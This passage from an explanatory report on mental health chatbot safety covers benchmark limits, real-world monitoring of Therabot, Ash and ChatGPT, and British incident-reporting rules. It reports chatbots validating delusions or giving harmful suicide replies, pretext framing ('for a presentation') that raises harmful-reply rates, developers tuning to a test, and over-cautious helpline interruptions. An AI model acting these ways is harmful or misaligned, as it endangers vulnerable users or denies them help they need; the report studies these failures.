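Results from other tests of recent models are similar, though the tests measure different things. For Mpathic's suicide test, 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies but wasn't always proactive enough. Weilnhammer and colleagues audited nine chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 had the highest, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. It is mildly reassuring that two separate teams ranked the same model first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

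A chatbot can do well on VERA-MH and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover. Each conversation starts afresh, so harm that builds over weeks won't appear. The judge reads only the text, so a service whose duty clinician phones everyone at risk gets no credit for it. The sample is also too small to rule out rare failures. If 200 conversations produced no harmful rating, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which is more than 50 times the preprint's highest P1. A safety case could reasonably cite VERA-MH as evidence that a chatbot has no common, obvious fault in handling suicide risk, but it would need other evidence for anything rarer.

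Companies may also train their chatbots for the test. Spring Health describes improving its own AI's VERA-MH score to 82 through repeated revisions. Tests are meant to find faults that developers can fix, but after those fixes the score is weaker evidence of how the AI will respond to users who don't resemble the personas. A company could guard against this by keeping some personas hidden from its developers until the final check.

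### Missing advice as a hazard

Hazard lists tend to describe something the chatbot says, such as a calorie target or an endorsement of a delusion, but a reply can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested this by putting 2,075 questions to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta. Their method, UTCO, is named after the four parts they used to build each question: who the user is, the topic, the context and the tone. Some of the contexts came from real posts on support forums.

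Three people checked each answer for hallucinations (false or invented clinical content) and omissions (missing advice that a reasonable person would expect). Hallucinations appeared in 6.5% of answers and omissions in 13.2%. The difference was much greater for questions about crisis and suicide, where 4.3% of answers had a hallucination and 36.2% had an omission. Questions about medication had the highest hallucination rate, at 10.9%.

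When the stakes were highest, the model was about eight times as likely to leave out something important as to make something up. A filter that scans replies for false or dangerous statements will pass a kind, accurate answer that never mentions getting help. To catch omissions, the maker has to specify what a safe answer must contain and test for it, as VERA-MH does when its judge checks whether the chatbot guided the user to human care.

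The wording of the question mattered more than who was asking. When the researchers compared failures with otherwise similar questions that had been answered well, they found no reliable difference in the users' backgrounds or the tone labels. But the contexts that led to omissions were harder to read and longer, averaging 21.6 words against 12.9, with more subordinate clauses and unclear pronouns. People in distress often write like that, so a test set of short, tidy questions will probably make a chatbot look safer than it is.

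The exact rates apply only to one fairly old model answering a single message. A chatbot that omits a crisis number in its first reply might give it in the second. The annotators also had to decide what advice a reader would expect, and a stricter group would have found more omissions.

Requiring safety advice everywhere would create the opposite hazard. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that over-cautious replies can disrupt therapy exercises. Someone learning to face a feared situation may need to stay with the discomfort, and a chatbot that breaks off to offer a helpline teaches them that the discomfort was dangerous. VERA-MH treats false alarms as having low potential for harm. That seems right for a single conversation about suicide, but less so for a course of treatment that the chatbot keeps interrupting.

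### Patients unlike those in the test

A more basic objection is that no fixed set of tests can cover the patients who matter most. Garcia, Chua and Brah point out in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) that a language model tends to give the reply that suits a typical person, but psychiatric patients may interpret the same words very differently. If someone writes that a drug cartel is after them and asks what to do, advice to call the police or hide is sensible for most people but confirms the delusion of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia.

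Garcia and colleagues accept that training and testing the chatbot on such patients would help, but say it could still fail in situations it hasn't learned. A model can learn how people with paranoia typically talk, but not every combination of illness and circumstance. They imagine a patient whose paranoia flares up when their routine breaks down. Snow closes the only shop, the patient fears running out of medication, and the partner who usually calms them is stranded at work. If the chatbot suggests calling the partner, which is generally good advice, it reminds this patient how alone they are.

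P2 varies so much between people that an average can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad reply harms 1 in 100 people in a small vulnerable group and 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. If the vulnerable group makes up 1% of users, the average P2 is about 1 in 9,000, which is within the preprint's range. But that 1% suffers about 91% of the harm, and a test with 100 randomly chosen personas would include only one from that group on average.

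Testers can partly answer this by including far more vulnerable users than a random sample would, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) simulated 15 patients with alcohol problems, whose modelled thoughts and feelings changed during therapy. Across 369 sessions with six AI agents, it found that some agents validated delusions or failed to calm a suicidal patient. But the atypicality objection also applies to simulated patients. A language model playing someone with paranoia will tend to produce a typical version of it, so the test may leave out the unusual patients the chatbot handles badly.

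Garcia and colleagues conclude that certification should cover a particular use in a particular setting, and should never be final. They propose four phases:

1. Clinicians closely supervise the chatbot in a low-risk use, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for mild depression, and look for the point where it starts to fail.
2. The chatbot moves to a neighbouring group, such as people with both depression and anxiety, with new tests for that group.
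3. Wider use begins, but only for the groups and settings already tested.
4. Monitoring continues, and an update or new evidence of harm can send the chatbot back to an earlier phase.

This resembles the staged authorisation that the UK's National Commission recommended, and it would suit a therapy chatbot inside an NHS service, where staff know who the patients are. The obvious drawback is delay. The paper acknowledges that the patient in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either. A cautious rollout leaves such people with nothing for longer. The paper replies that about 23% of Americans have some form of mental illness, so even a small fraction of them who misread a chatbot would be a large group. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a slow rollout would prevent more harm than it causes, which depends on how much the chatbot helps everyone else.

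The proposal also assumes that someone controls who uses the product. General-purpose chatbots went straight to wide use, so they have no earlier phase to return to. Even a specialist app certified for mild anxiety will attract people with psychosis if anyone can download it, which is foreseeable misuse. Asking about diagnoses at sign-up would help a little, but some of the patients most at risk don't believe they are ill.

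## Monitoring real conversations: Therabot, Ash and ChatGPT

Simulated tests cover only the kinds of users their designers thought of, so a chatbot's maker also has to monitor real conversations. Staff can read every reply, or software can either pick out conversations for clinicians to check or estimate how often problems occur across a huge service. Figures have been published for one chatbot monitored in each of these ways: Therabot, Ash and ChatGPT.

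### Therabot: staff read everything

Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth built Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people used Therabot, which leaves 104 in the waiting-list comparison group.

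The app prompted participants daily for four weeks, and they could use it unprompted for another four. Symptoms of all three conditions fell further in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. Users sent 260 messages on average and rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. The waiting list is a weak comparison, as it was in Tessa's trial, and Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to use an active control.

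Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, with participants' consent, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. A 2026 review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, says clinicians supervised every reply. Staff contacted participants directly after an inappropriate reply, according to an account reposted in Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025). Participants could therefore have read the reply before staff corrected it. Staff stepped in 15 times over a safety concern, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

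That is about 14 safety interventions and 12 corrections per 100 participants, although one person may have needed several. At the same rates, a million users would need roughly 264,000 interventions and corrections over the length of the trial, which is about 4,700 a day over eight weeks or 9,400 a day over four.

Reading the messages would take far more time than intervening. A million users with the same habits would send about 247 million messages. If each reply took ten seconds to check (an invented figure) and most of the messages fell within the four treatment weeks, checking them would take about 4,600 full-time readers. Scaling up from one person for 106 users gives about 9,400. Both figures are higher than the 2,900 reviewers estimated earlier for ChatGPT's 700 million users, because that estimate assumed software had already picked out one user in 1,000. The work would also be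 monotonous. Staff in the trial corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, so at ten seconds per reply, a reader would go more than five hours between corrections.

The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with the people watching it. Participants who know that a researcher is reading their messages may feel looked after or hold something back, and either could affect the results. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told MedPath that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care". His team was still testing Therabot in August 2026, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), and Heinz described it as a companion for exercises patients do between therapy sessions.

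Few other developers monitor conversations this closely. The 2026 review found that most studies of generative mental health chatbots reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbots. Clare and Emohaa were among the exceptions. Their moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content.

### Ash: software picks out what clinicians read

Ash, Slingshot AI's wellness app, has two layers of protection. The conversational model is supposed to detect risk and offer crisis contacts. Separately, a filter scans the user's messages for signs of suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks the messages it flags. If that model also detects risk, the app shows a banner with crisis contacts and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

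*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) first repeated four published safety tests on Ash and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, running each prompt 100 times. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, which used plainly unsafe requests and attempts to get round a refusal.

The third test came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 29% for GPT-5.2 and 12% for GPT-5. When the user said the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10% and GPT-5's to 13%, which removed most of Ash's advantage over GPT-5. All 18 counts of harmful replies from OpenAI's models are exact multiples of ten, which separate runs would almost never produce, so someone may have rounded them or scaled them up from fewer runs.

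The fourth test measured how often each model directly answered 30 questions about suicide. Ash did so 11.27% of the time and GPT-5 54.4%. The study's abstract presents these as rates of "enabling or harmful content", but many of the questions were harmless or asked for help. About 87% of Ash's direct answers were to four questions from people seeking help with suicidal thoughts, their own or somebody else's. When asked for the best online resources for someone with such thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer only 25% of the time, and a low rate on that question is not a sign of safety.

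For the audit, the researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had opted in to sharing their data. A language model assessed each conversation four times. Two psychologists reviewed the conversations that the model flagged and the app's own safety classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement. To reach the psychologists, a conversation needed at least one flag from the four assessments in the September 2025 batch and at least three in the December batch.

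| Conversations | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of those, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| No risk found | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Risk confirmed, and no crisis contacts given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the only clue was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

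The audit gives good evidence that the two layers tend to miss different things. The conversational model offered crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed. In one case, a user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the code later appeared on its own, the classifier missed it but the conversational model recognised it.

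Stamatis and colleagues' headline result, that failure rates were far higher in the tests than in real use, is weaker because most of the real conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm, while nearly every test prompt did. They found three failures in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%. About 536 of those conversations involved risk, if the 456 that both the judge and the classifier flagged were genuine. Among those 536, the failure rate would be 0.56%, slightly more than the 0.4% in the third test. This comparison is also rough, because the tests measured harmful content from the conversational model without the classifier, while the audit counted only missing crisis contacts. A reply that gave both a crisis number and dangerous information would have passed the audit, as would most of the referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine.

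The three failures are also a minimum, as the researchers acknowledge. No psychologist read the other 19,200 conversations, and if one in 1,000 of those contained a risk that Ash missed, there would be 19 more failures. The judge probably missed some risks, because its instructions treat a user's explicit denial of intent as strong evidence against flagging a conversation. If a user had a plan but denied it, the psychologists would probably never have seen the conversation.

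Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, so people with a stake in the result helped to choose what counted as a failure and how doubtful a conversation had to be before a psychologist saw it. They also raised that threshold between the two batches, which makes the December score of zero less reassuring. The counts may still be right, and a company with something to hide would probably not have described its three failures in such detail.

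### Ash's regulatory status

Ash is on sale in the United States without FDA authorisation, which no generative AI device had received by September 2026. In its slides for the FDA's advisory panel, Slingshot AI presented Ash as a wellbeing app under the general wellness policy, not for diagnosis, treatment or use in a crisis. A few months earlier, the company had announced the same app in *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025).

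Britain's MHRA counts that kind of promotion as evidence of a medical purpose. In January 2026 Slingshot told its British users that Ash would no longer be available because of concerns that it broke the rules (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*). The company also blocked the app in Illinois after the state passed its therapy law, according to Fortune (2025). In a message to users there, the company complained that the law left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

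Slingshot says Ash is not built for crises, yet roughly one in 37 of the conversations sampled in its audit appears to have involved suicide or self-harm. This is at least foreseeable misuse, but the United States does not require makers of wellness products to analyse it, so Slingshot did the audit voluntarily.

### ChatGPT: estimates for a whole service

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the three percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users. The table includes the third, calculated the same way.

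| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI also tested how often an updated GPT-5 followed its rules in difficult conversations. It reported 91% for suicide and self-harm, 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems (up from 27% for the previous version), and 97% for emotional reliance (up from 50%). OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its models were likely to get wrong, so the 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply each week.

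A safety analyst needs to know the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI said only that this rate had fallen by an estimated 65% for suicide and self-harm, without giving the starting rate. If 10% of replies were poor before the update, 3.5% would be poor after it, but if 1% were poor before, the new rate would be 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one reply a week, 42,000 of those replies would be poor in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

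Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any failure rate depends partly on who is judging. They still found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o.

These estimates are now more than a year old, and OpenAI has replaced the model they describe. It said it would test future models before release for emotional reliance and for emergencies other than suicide. It also warned that its definitions and methods would change, so later measurements might not be comparable with these. A fall in the published numbers could therefore reflect a new definition rather than safer replies.

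### Why most alarms are false

When an event is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that a detector catches 90% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On OpenAI's estimate, a million weekly users would include 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning or intent. The detector would catch 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

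The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of people who are at risk, *s* is the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The next table applies the same detector to four of OpenAI's estimates, two counted by user and two by message.

| Per million | Real cases | Caught | False alarms | Correct alerts |
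|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, suicidal planning or intent | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Users, psychosis or mania | 700 | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Messages, psychosis or mania | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

A second check reduces false alarms but misses more people at risk. If another model reviewed the 11,335 alerts in the first row, kept 90% of the real ones and rejected 90% of the false ones, 1,215 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones would remain. More than half of the remaining alerts would be right, but the system would catch 81% of people at risk instead of 90%. The previous section's pairs of detectors had the opposite effect, with fewer misses and more false alarms, because either detector could raise the alarm.

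Real systems have the same problem. In the Ash audit, 77% of the conversations that reached the psychologists contained no risk. In a small trial of another supervised chatbot, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert, and a clinician who reviewed the alerts found none serious enough for a phone call (*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*). That trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts. If its results held for a million users, clinicians would have to review at least 80,000 alerts and would find no urgent cases.

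OpenAI's own estimates could have the same problem. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. The company acknowledges the problem in a footnote but gives no error rate for its detector. The 0.15% also misses some people, because it covers only explicit signs, and many people who are planning suicide never state it plainly.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. An unnecessary banner with a crisis number is a small annoyance, but an unnecessary police visit could be frightening and even dangerous. A service can therefore show the banner at weak signs of risk and require much stronger evidence before involving another person.

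### Privacy, consent and silence

False alarms also increase the loss of privacy from monitoring. In the first example, staff who reviewed every alert would read the conversations of about seven people who were not at risk for each person who was. Across 800 million users, they would read the conversations of nearly eight million people who were not at risk every week. Some of those people would be writing about an affair, an abortion or a crime, and the company would have to store what its reviewers saw.

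*Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) quotes a lawyer who points out that UK and EU law sets a high bar for processing personal data of this kind but does not rule it out. Consent makes monitoring easier to defend, but it excludes people who refuse, and they may well include those with the most to hide, such as someone planning suicide who fears that a stranger will intervene. Therabot's participants agreed to monitoring when they joined the trial, and Ash's audit covered only users who had opted in. OpenAI's estimates come from ordinary traffic, so they don't leave out people who would refuse, but its users presumably agreed to general terms and not to a study of their mental health.

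A more serious objection is that people who know they are being watched may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. Suppose 1,000 users would mention such thoughts to a chatbot, and its detector catches 90% of them. If 200 of them keep quiet once they learn that staff read the alerts, the detector finds 720 people instead of 900. The maker would count fewer crises, which would look like an improvement. The 200 would also lose any help the chatbot might have given them.

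Therabot is some evidence against the worst version of this fear. Its users knew that people were reading their messages, but they still sent hundreds of them and reported a strong bond with the chatbot. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* notes that trial users say they are about as willing to disclose sensitive information to these chatbots as in traditional therapy. But trial volunteers have already agreed to be observed, unlike a frightened teenager using a free app. A maker could get better evidence by asking former users in an anonymous survey what they had left out and why.

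Some safety measures do not require a person to read the conversation. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had begun sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model that applies its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also planned to let users add trusted contacts. Another app has a panic button that calls a loved one, and its founder told Fortune that the app would not call the police over messages about self-harm. These measures leave the user with more control.

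On balance, the case for monitoring is strong, because without it a chatbot's maker learns about failures from journalists and bereaved families. The case is much stronger for automatically changing the chatbot's replies, and for reviewing small samples of conversations with names removed, than for having people routinely read everything that software flags.

### What outsiders can verify

| Chatbot | Outsiders can check | Outsiders must take on trust |
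|---|---|---|
| Therabot | The trial's design, results and count of interventions | Whether staff noticed every bad reply |
| Ash | The test prompts, the judge's instructions and how the app replies today | What is in the 20,000 conversations |
| ChatGPT | How the current version replies to test prompts | How many users show signs of distress, how often the detector is wrong and how often real users get a poor reply |

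The two companies' most useful figures are all in the right-hand column, which helps explain why researchers know so little about how common harm is. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August review of 119 papers that catalogued 22 types of harm from chatbots based on language models. The review found that it was still unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

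Closing part of the gap would take little work. Slingshot could ask outside psychologists to read a random 3,000 of the conversations that its judge did not flag, with identifying details removed. At five minutes each, this would take 250 hours. If the psychologists found no missed risk, the true rate of missed cases would very probably be below one in 1,000, or fewer than 20 among the 19,200. OpenAI could do the same with a larger sample and publish its detector's error rates with the result, but it would first need to settle whether its users have agreed to let outsiders read what they wrote.

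## Reporting harm after release

Slingshot and OpenAI decided for themselves whether to publish what their monitoring found. By contrast, makers of medical devices sold in Great Britain must look for harm, report serious cases to the regulator, the MHRA, within days, and act on what they find. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) have required this since 16 June 2025. The rules bring Britain closer to EU law but differ from it in places, according to Covington's *UK's Medical Device Post-Market Surveillance Statutory Instrument Laid Before Parliament* (2024).

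*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* cover only medical devices, so they apply to a chatbot sold to treat depression but probably not to ChatGPT. According to the MHRA's 2025 guidance, they also exempt devices that a healthcare organisation makes in-house. An NHS trust that built its own therapy chatbot would therefore have no duties under them, although the chatbot could harm patients in the same ways.

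### What the maker has to collect

Every manufacturer needs a written surveillance plan. The plan must explain how the manufacturer will collect information on incidents, side effects, complaints and users' experiences, and track problems with similar devices in Britain and abroad. The manufacturer must also set thresholds for reassessing its risk analysis and update the analysis with what it learns.

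The maker of a therapy chatbot would have a weak argument for leaving harm from ChatGPT out of its search. The regulations define a similar device as one with a similar intended purpose and similar technology, and ChatGPT shares a therapy chatbot's technology but not its medical purpose. However, the plan must also cover any other relevant information, and the Raine lawsuit is clearly relevant to anyone who sells a generative therapy chatbot.

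The maker summarises its findings in a periodic report, at least every three years for a Class I device, every two years for Class IIa and every year for the higher classes. The MHRA sees the report only if it asks, and the maker then has three working days to supply it. A therapy chatbot sold only in Great Britain may well be in Class I, so its first report could come three years after launch. By then the chatbot may be running on a different language model, and people outside the company might never read the report.

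### Serious incidents and deadlines

Under the regulations, an incident can be a malfunction, a side effect that damages someone's health, or a design or instructions that prevent people from using the device safely. An incident is serious if it led, or might lead, to a death, a serious deterioration in anyone's health or a serious public health threat. Serious deterioration includes life-threatening injury, permanent impairment, chronic disease and admission to hospital.

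MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* sets out three conditions for when manufacturers must report a problem. An event must have occurred or a problem must have come to light, including a fault the manufacturer finds in its own testing. Someone must suspect that the device contributed. The event or problem must have caused, or been capable of causing, death or a serious deterioration in health.

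The third test covers near misses. Suppose a user tells a therapy chatbot about finding a home for the dog, which can be a warning sign of suicide, and the chatbot replies cheerfully. The user's sister happens to phone that evening, and nobody is hurt. The maker should still report the reply because another user who gets a similar one could die.

A very large service would struggle to report every near miss. In one of the earlier illustrations, ChatGPT gave 4,200 poor replies a week to people with signs of suicidal intent. If ChatGPT were a medical device, OpenAI might owe the MHRA thousands of reports a week. Once a manufacturer has found the cause or taken corrective action, the rules allow it to agree on periodic summaries instead, with one spreadsheet line per incident.

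The deadlines run from the day the maker becomes aware of the incident. EU Regulation 2017/745 sets the same deadlines as Great Britain's rules, while US rules (Title 21, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations) generally allow more time.

| Type of incident | Great Britain and EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days | 5 working days, if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
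| Death | 10 days | 30 days |
| Unanticipated serious deterioration | 10 days | 30 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days | 30 days |

A deterioration is "unanticipated" if the maker's risk analysis doesn't cover the situation that caused it. The maker has 10 days to report an unanticipated deterioration and 15 days to report one its analysis covered. Any source of information can start the reporting period, including a journal article or a social media post. A maker that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must still report it.

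In the EU, makers report to national regulators. According to ANSM's *How to declare if you are a manufacturer or distributor*, for example, makers must report incidents that occurred in France to the French regulator. The United States also requires hospitals to report deaths that a device may have caused, and the FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. However, the FDA doesn't enforce incident reporting for general wellness products, and Slingshot presents Ash as one.

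The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (August 2025) gives examples from mental health, including virtual reality therapy that malfunctions and leaves a patient disoriented, AI assessments that lead to a wrong diagnosis, and therapy chatbots whose responses enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. According to its *Regulating and Evaluating Digital Mental Health Technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), the MHRA has added similar examples to its guidance for makers of medical software. Makers would now find it hard to argue that a conversation can't cause a reportable incident.

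Makers should also report injuries that a chatbot's replies cause indirectly. MHRA's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* describes indirect harm as the most probable kind for medical software, and gives the example of a skin cancer app whose wrong result persuades someone not to see a doctor. Delusions fit the reporting system less easily, because a belief that strengthens over six weeks has no obvious date of onset and the maker may not find any single reply that it would call the incident.

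### Trends and corrective action

Makers must also report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents, including those too minor to report individually, if they think the increase could seriously affect the risk analysis. Suppose a maker expects 20 complaints a month about worsening anxiety. That number would typically vary by four or five by chance, so the maker might set its threshold for investigating at 30. If an update brings 45 complaints in a month, the maker has to investigate.

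Under-reporting distorts trends less than it distorts totals. If only one harmed user in 50 complains, complaints should still double when harm doubles. But they may also double after a newspaper story about chatbots. The maker also chooses the expected number of complaints and the statistical method, so if its forecast is too high, it might not have to report a real increase.

Under the regulations, a field safety corrective action is an action a maker takes to reduce a risk of death or serious harm from a device already in use. Recalls and software updates can both qualify. The maker normally sends the MHRA a report and a draft of the notice to users before acting, but can act first in an emergency. For an app, the MHRA also wants the notice to appear in the app or the app store. Afterwards, the maker must provide evidence that the action worked.

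Someone removed Tessa's advice about snacks in October 2022 without public notice. Under these rules, the maker of a regulated chatbot in Great Britain must now tell both the regulator and users if it removes wording because the wording could seriously harm users.

### How one harm gets lost

Suppose a woman in Leeds with bipolar disorder uses a therapy chatbot that its maker has registered as a medical device. She tells it that she is sleeping four hours a night and has never felt better, and it congratulates her on her energy. Three weeks later she is in hospital with mania. Her admission makes this a serious incident, but the maker can't report it without first hearing about it.

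Research for the MHRA by Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad of the firm Woodnewton, published in November 2025, suggests several reasons why harm might not be reported. They spoke to 39 teenagers, 30 professionals such as GPs, therapists and social workers, and 131 adults, nearly all of whom had a diagnosed or self-reported mental health condition. They mostly used group discussions, which are good for finding out how people think about reporting but can't show what percentage would report.

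The woman may not see what happened as harm from the chatbot. Participants thought it would be very hard to recognise such harm in themselves, because mental health fluctuates for many other reasons. They also tended to blame themselves. When the researchers asked them to imagine a fitness app whose wrong advice caused a serious back injury, many said they would assume they were at fault and stop using the app. Someone who has had manic episodes before has even more reason to look for the cause in herself.

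Someone who suspects that the chatbot caused harm may not know that it is a regulated device. Most participants assumed that a regulator oversaw X-ray machines and blood pressure monitors, but not the apps on their phones.

She may also never have heard of the Yellow Card scheme, which patients and clinicians can use to report harm from medicines and devices to the MHRA. In unpublished research from 2024, only 14% of the public felt they knew even a little about it. None of the participants in the 2025 study named it unprompted as the place to report an app. When the researchers showed them the website, almost all were impressed, but they found nothing on its front page to suggest it covered mental health apps.

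The study is inconsistent about how much it matters that people don't know how to report. Its summary lists this among the main reasons people would stay silent, but one chapter finds that people were confident they could find the right body if they wanted to. Motivation may be the larger problem. Reporting is a lot to ask of someone who has just left hospital, since a Yellow Card report brings no treatment or compensation. The researchers compare making one to giving blood.

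A patient's psychiatrist is probably the best route for reporting harm. Participants were much more confident that professionals would notice harm, and said they would tell a clinician who had recommended the app. But the clinician may not report it. Most of the healthcare professionals knew about Yellow Card, but none had connected it with mental health apps until the researchers raised it. One GP said, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems."

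Even if the complaint reaches the maker, its staff may conclude that she relapsed because people with bipolar disorder often do. The regulations require only a "reasonably possible" causal link, and the MHRA can overrule a maker that denies an incident was serious. But if she complained only to the maker, the MHRA will usually not know about the incident, and the maker's decision will stand.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people, 300 of them suspect the chatbot, and 100 of those think a regulator might be interested. If 14% of the 100 know about Yellow Card and half of those fill in the form, the MHRA receives seven reports. Only the 14% is a real figure, but the example shows why a regulator with seven reports can't tell whether a product has harmed seven people or 1,000.

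The MHRA's August 2025 report gives no count of reports about chatbots or other mental health products. Anyone can look up Yellow Card reports on individual medicines, and professionals in the Woodnewton study wanted the same for these products. A published count would at least let outsiders notice a sudden rise in reports, although a low count would be weak evidence of safety.

Participants wanted the reporting route inside the app. They suggested regular check-ins on how things are going, where a very low score would lead to a question about harm and then to Yellow Card. They also wanted praise and complaints to go through the same channel, because more people would use it. An in-app route seems likely to work better than a separate website, especially for teenagers, who said they were extremely unlikely to use one.

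It might still miss the woman in Leeds, who would probably have given the chatbot top marks in the week before her admission. Asking how many hours she had slept would have been more useful than asking whether she was satisfied.

### What counts as harm in therapy

Clinical trials should record harm better than volunteers do, because researchers are already following each participant. The MHRA's August report cites a 2023 review by Gómez Bergin and colleagues, who found that only six of 23 trials of digital mental health products, or 26%, reported adverse events (unwanted medical occurrences) in their main publication. With so few trials, the true figure for the whole field could be from about a tenth to nearly a half. Some of the other trials may have recorded such events without publishing them there.

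Researchers also disagree about what to record. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024) asked 20 experts in digital mental health how to adapt rules written for drugs. The experts proposed ideas, then rated 64 statements over two more rounds, seeing the group's ratings before the last round. At least 80% of the experts agreed on each of 41 statements.

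Nearly all of them agreed that the usual definition of a serious event, which includes death, hospitalisation and birth defects, doesn't suit psychological treatment. All agreed that "serious" should include serious effects on mood, behaviour and daily functioning. They wanted suicide attempts and increases in self-harm to count even without hospitalisation, and 89% would add any harm lasting more than six months.

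British medical device law already covers some of these harms, because it treats an incident that *might* lead to death as serious even if no one goes to hospital. A suicide attempt after a chatbot's encouragement would clearly count. It would be harder to classify a case as serious if someone spent seven months withdrawn from friends and unable to work, unless the maker accepted that the person had developed a chronic disease.

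Short-term worsening is more contentious. Good therapy can be upsetting, since a person with a phobia has to face what they fear and a person with trauma may have to talk about it. In the expert panel, 89% agreed that this short-term distress is part of therapy and not an adverse event, but 83% said it still needs monitoring because it can turn into lasting harm. Taher and colleagues report that about 3% to 10% of psychotherapy patients get worse during treatment, and some of this worsening may be permanent.

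The exemption is reasonable for a therapist who planned the distress and will see the patient next week. It is riskier for a chatbot, which may upset someone at midnight and have no further contact with them if they close the app. A maker that classified all distress as therapeutic could hide a real fault. To avoid this, the maker could record distress before an exercise, straight afterwards and a week later, and count it as an adverse event if it hasn't subsided. Some of the experts worked for companies that sell digital therapies and stand to benefit from a narrow definition, although the panel widened the definition in most other respects.

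Of the specialists on the panel, 83% also said they hadn't known that Yellow Card accepts reports about digital mental health therapies.

### Ten deaths among a million users

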